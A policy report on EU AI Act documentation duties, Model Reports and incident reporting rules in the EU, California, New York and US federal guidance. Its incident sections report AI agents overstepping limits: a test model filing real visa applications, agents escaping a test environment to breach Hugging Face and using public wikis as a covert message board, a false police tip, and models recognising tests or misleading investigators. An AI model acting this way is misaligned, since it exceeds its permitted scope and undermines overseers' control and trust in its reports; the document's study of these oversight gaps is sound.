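The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules start to apply on different dates. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must document their training, testing and evaluation results and keep this technical documentation up to date.

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties. Under its terms, developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence.

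The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is the Code's template, with a version number and the date of the last update at the top. Developers give some entries to "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own applications. They share the entries meant for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities only if the Office requests them.

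| Field | What the developer enters | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier and the public versions that the form covers | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a hash or the web address of the service | Yes | No |
| Model dependencies | For a derived model, the base model and its version | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Uses that the developer intends, or those it restricts | Yes | Yes |
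| Training process | The main steps, and what the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |

The authenticity field nearly provides the link between document and served model that Abraham and Bucknall found missing. A hash would identify a downloadable model exactly. But for a model served online, the developer can enter a web address, which may stay the same when the model changes. The form also has no field specifically for harms found in use, and neither did the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

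Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains the form, developers update their documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model. They keep the old documents until ten years after the model went on the market. For a model launched in August 2025, the developer would have to keep a replaced document until August 2035, whether it was replaced in 2026 or 2034.

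The chapter does not define "relevant change", so a developer could decide that a slight change in tone does not count. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to have a subtle effect.

Downstream providers can ask for further information they need to understand a model's limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The clinic in the earlier example could ask how its base model handles questions about medicines. Its patients have no such right, because the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation.

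Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the form will probably do little for most of the Hugging Face cards that Rao and colleagues studied. Anyone who alters a model enough to become the provider of a new one has to document only the alteration. Together with the field for the base model, this gives readers a reference to the original document instead of a copy of its warnings.

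The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, will require the original supplier of an AI system to tell a company about "known limitations and failure modes" if the company turns the system into a "high-risk" one. High-risk is the Act's category for uses such as hiring and education. The requirement starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and suppliers can avoid it by clearly stating that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one.

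### What prompts a new safety report

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

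Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is useful because the developer has to decide in advance what would change its assessment.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds. Only the second row's illustrations in the second column come from the Code.

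| Ground for an update | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the report comes true | The explanation relied on a filter, and users have found a way around it |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools change materially | Further post-training, a new tool, or more computing power for each answer |
| People use the model differently, or companies build it into different applications | Many users start asking a general chatbot for deeply personal advice |
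| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | Another developer's agents break into a company's systems |
| New findings show that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate | Researchers discover that the model recognised the tests |

If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For other updates, it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model passes the Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models. Each updated report includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. The AI Office gets access to the report within five business days.

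If these rules had applied in April 2025, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o would have been a borderline case. OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour through further training, which is one of the listed grounds for revising the report. But the report concerns systemic risks, and every signatory must assess only four of these: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Public mental health is listed only as an example of other risks to consider. A developer that did not see flattery as a systemic risk could have released the update without revising its report.

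The public might not have seen a revised report anyway, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Evidence from other models as warning and reassurance

The Code lets developers use evidence from another model as a warning or as a reassurance. It sets much stricter conditions for reassurance, which seems right because a mistaken reassurance does more damage.

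Warnings can come from "model-independent information", which the Code defines as information that can inform the assessment of several models and is not tied to one. Developers may gather it from research papers, incident databases, studies of other models on the market, or interviews with vulnerable people. They then use it to design tests of their own model. Derczynski and colleagues' Risk Cards would suit this purpose well. An incident with a similar model can also be grounds for updating a Model Report, even if another company made that model.

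To use another model as reassurance, a developer first needs a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights.
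- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk if it also meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
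- The developer knows of no differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

A model that passes needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it passes for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates are no longer required either.

Developers could rarely meet the second condition if they applied it literally. If a new model is only as capable as the old one, each of its benchmark scores is about as likely to be higher as lower. With four independent benchmarks, the chance that none is higher is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The Code therefore allows a negligible margin of error and lets developers disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

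Chance can also hide a real gain. If each model answers 400 questions and gets about half of them right, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. A model that is truly 3 points better would score no higher than its reference about one time in five. The Code calls for developers to leave a wide safety margin for such errors but doesn't specify how wide.

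Benchmarks of ability can also miss changes in behaviour, as happened with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. The third condition covers these changes only if the developer knows of them or has reason to suspect an increase in risk, so a developer that had not run the right test could judge in good faith that its model meets the condition.

Another weak point is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been through the Code's assessment. But if a reference model loses its status, the developer relying on it has six months to find another or complete the skipped steps. By contrast, nobody on Hugging Face has to revise a risk statement copied from another model card when the original turns out to be wrong.

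### European duties enforceable in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (AI Data & Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

| Duty | Enforceable in December 2026 |
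|---|---|
| Documentation for models released since 2 August 2025, plus risk assessment and incident reports if they pose systemic risk | Yes |
| The same duties for older models | No, from August 2027 |
| Incident reports about high-risk systems | Not in practice, before December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The Code's own commitments | No, but the Act binds developers whether or not they have signed |

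GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is therefore in the first row, and GPT-4o, from 2024, in the second.

The duty in the third row, to report incidents with high-risk systems, comes from the European Union's *Article 73* and starts on 2 August 2026. The omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duty covers hardly any systems. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, likewise treats only the reporting duty for general-purpose models as in effect.

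The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of overseeing most applications that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep relevant data, and impose daily penalties. It must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies, so the public may eventually learn about some faults.

### Incident reports in Europe, California and New York

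Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code specifies what the reports must contain and when they are due. A first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. Developers keep their records for at least five years.

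Public incident databases usually lack these details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that developers have to collect such information continuously, because much of it may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of "frontier" models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and amendments in 2026 brought its wording close to California's. In the table below, the California column describes the law as signed, and the New York column describes the act as amended.

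| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What counts | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Theft of or tampering with weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
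| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The state's new AI oversight office |
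| Publication | No duty to publish reports | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the oversight office |
| In force | Yes, for models released since August 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

California defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European threshold is much lower, since one death is enough.

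High-risk systems will have their own European reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. Companies can meet them with an incomplete first report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says one purpose of these reports is to alert authorities to harmful patterns early enough to act.

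### US federal arrangements

In October 2026 the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The day after his appointment, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA released voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

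The three agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so undermines its operator's safeguards, such as limits on the task or human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker was the main cause, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

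Hoefer's main example is a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. No attacker was involved and nobody was hurt, so a law that covers only injuries or break-ins would probably not apply.

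Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew of the problem. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part, because Europe's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's from when it discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

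### Three events against the thresholds

The table applies the rules to a death linked to a chatbot, an invented court citation, and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Most entries are interpretations of the rules, not official decisions. The New York column assumes the act is already in force.

| Event | EU | California | New York | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
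| Death linked to a chatbot | Report within 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report | Not normally a control incident |
| Invented court citation | Normally no report | No report | No report | Not a control incident |
| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI notified the authorities | Below the threshold, officials said | Probably no report | Probably a control incident |

The European duty to report a death begins when the developer knows, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model directly or indirectly led to it. In a case like Adam Raine's today, a lawsuit that quoted the conversations would probably start the ten-day reporting period, if it had not already started. But if the family found the conversations only months later, as in the case NPR described, the developer might have no reason to report until then. A developer that files a report could still deny responsibility,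 because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

If a chatbot gives a terrible answer in an ordinary conversation and one person dies as a result, the death would probably not count under California's law, because the chatbot has not obviously escaped anyone's control. Many separate deaths would not necessarily count as a catastrophe either, since the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

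Invented citations fall below all these thresholds. Those in *Mata v. Avianca* wasted time and money but came nowhere near causing serious harm to health or property. In Europe, an invented case that helped send someone to prison might raise a question of fundamental rights. Otherwise, Charlotin's list could double in length without anyone having to report a case to a regulator.

While OpenAI was testing its agents' security skills, the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Californian officials judged the incident to be below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Their judgement fits the wording of SB 53, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law's provision on deception has no such limit,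 but it concerns a model that deceives its own developer.

OpenAI did notify the EU, whose rules give developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with competitors. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations of this breach found concrete lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions.

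A less damaging episode fell below even the European threshold. OpenAI's agents had also used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis compared the episode with the Act's definition of a serious incident and found no death, no disrupted infrastructure and no published sign of a rights violation. The only arguable harm was to property, and it was hardly serious. OpenAI conceded in September that it needed to disclose more about such behaviour and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it.

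### Proposals to widen reporting

GovAI's brief argues that the current rules do not reliably bring incidents to light. The public learned of the recent ones from researchers, AI companies, firms that agents had broken into, and government testers. The table below lists the brief's seven proposals and the problem each one addresses. The problem listed for attribution is a likely one, and the others are described above.

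| Proposal | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The agents' use of the wiki fell below the European threshold |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face breach happened during a test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | The EU accepted a notification without one |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | A victim may see an intrusion without knowing which company's model was behind it |
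| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs may be overwritten before anyone notices an incident |
| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them |
| Require plans for repairs, check them, and share the lessons | A competitor's model may have the same fault |

The first two proposals would have the clearest effect on the record, because they would cover events that regulators may never hear about now. Independent investigation matters most when the only account comes from the company itself. The agents' operator holds the logs and has an obvious interest in how the incident is described.

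GovAI's brief is about frontier developers. Matias and Zhang, in a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab on New York's rules, argue that incident reporting must also cover open models and agents. The RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, but neither measures what a model can do once someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. Matias and Zhang would rather judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting.

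Their strongest example is from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model might never learn of an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy the models. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, so an agent's own account of an incident may be unreliable.

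This would close a gap but be much harder to enforce. Europe's rules were written with perhaps 15 companies in mind, while hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. A small firm that has adapted an open model may not have the logs to reconstruct what happened. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which could be based on a form like FLARE-AI's.

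### Burden, over-reporting and confidentiality

The EU has already postponed some duties because of the burden. According to the recitals of the omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance costs "heavier than expected". The Code allows smaller companies to submit less detailed Model Reports. Under the Commission's draft guidance, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would report most incidents only under those rules. This would avoid duplicate work, but AI regulators could miss some incidents unless the authorities exchange reports.

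A broader definition of an incident could also produce more reports than regulators can investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, though it notes that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there would be 4 million bad responses about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If each counted as a near miss, regulators would receive about 11,000 reports a day. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, staff could hardly investigate each one.

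The Code lets developers combine similar serious incidents in one report and describe related near misses with aggregate data. A regulator would learn more from a monthly rate of bad responses for each model version than from thousands of separate forms. Individual reports are better suited to rare events such as the Hugging Face breach, where the sequence of actions matters.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Hoefer points out that the most useful report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The Code assures companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance does not prevent its use as evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. For voluntary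 schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

Such protection should probably cover the act of reporting, not the harm itself. Otherwise, a company could block a family's claim over a death by promptly reporting the death.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, favours timely notice to "the right sets of actors". Limiting circulation makes sense for a security fault that others could exploit before it is repaired, but less sense for a tendency to flatter users or invent court cases, because users can protect themselves only if they know about the problem. California's annual summaries will be anonymised and will combine incidents, so a company whose application uses a faulty model may be unable to tell from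 them that its model is affected.
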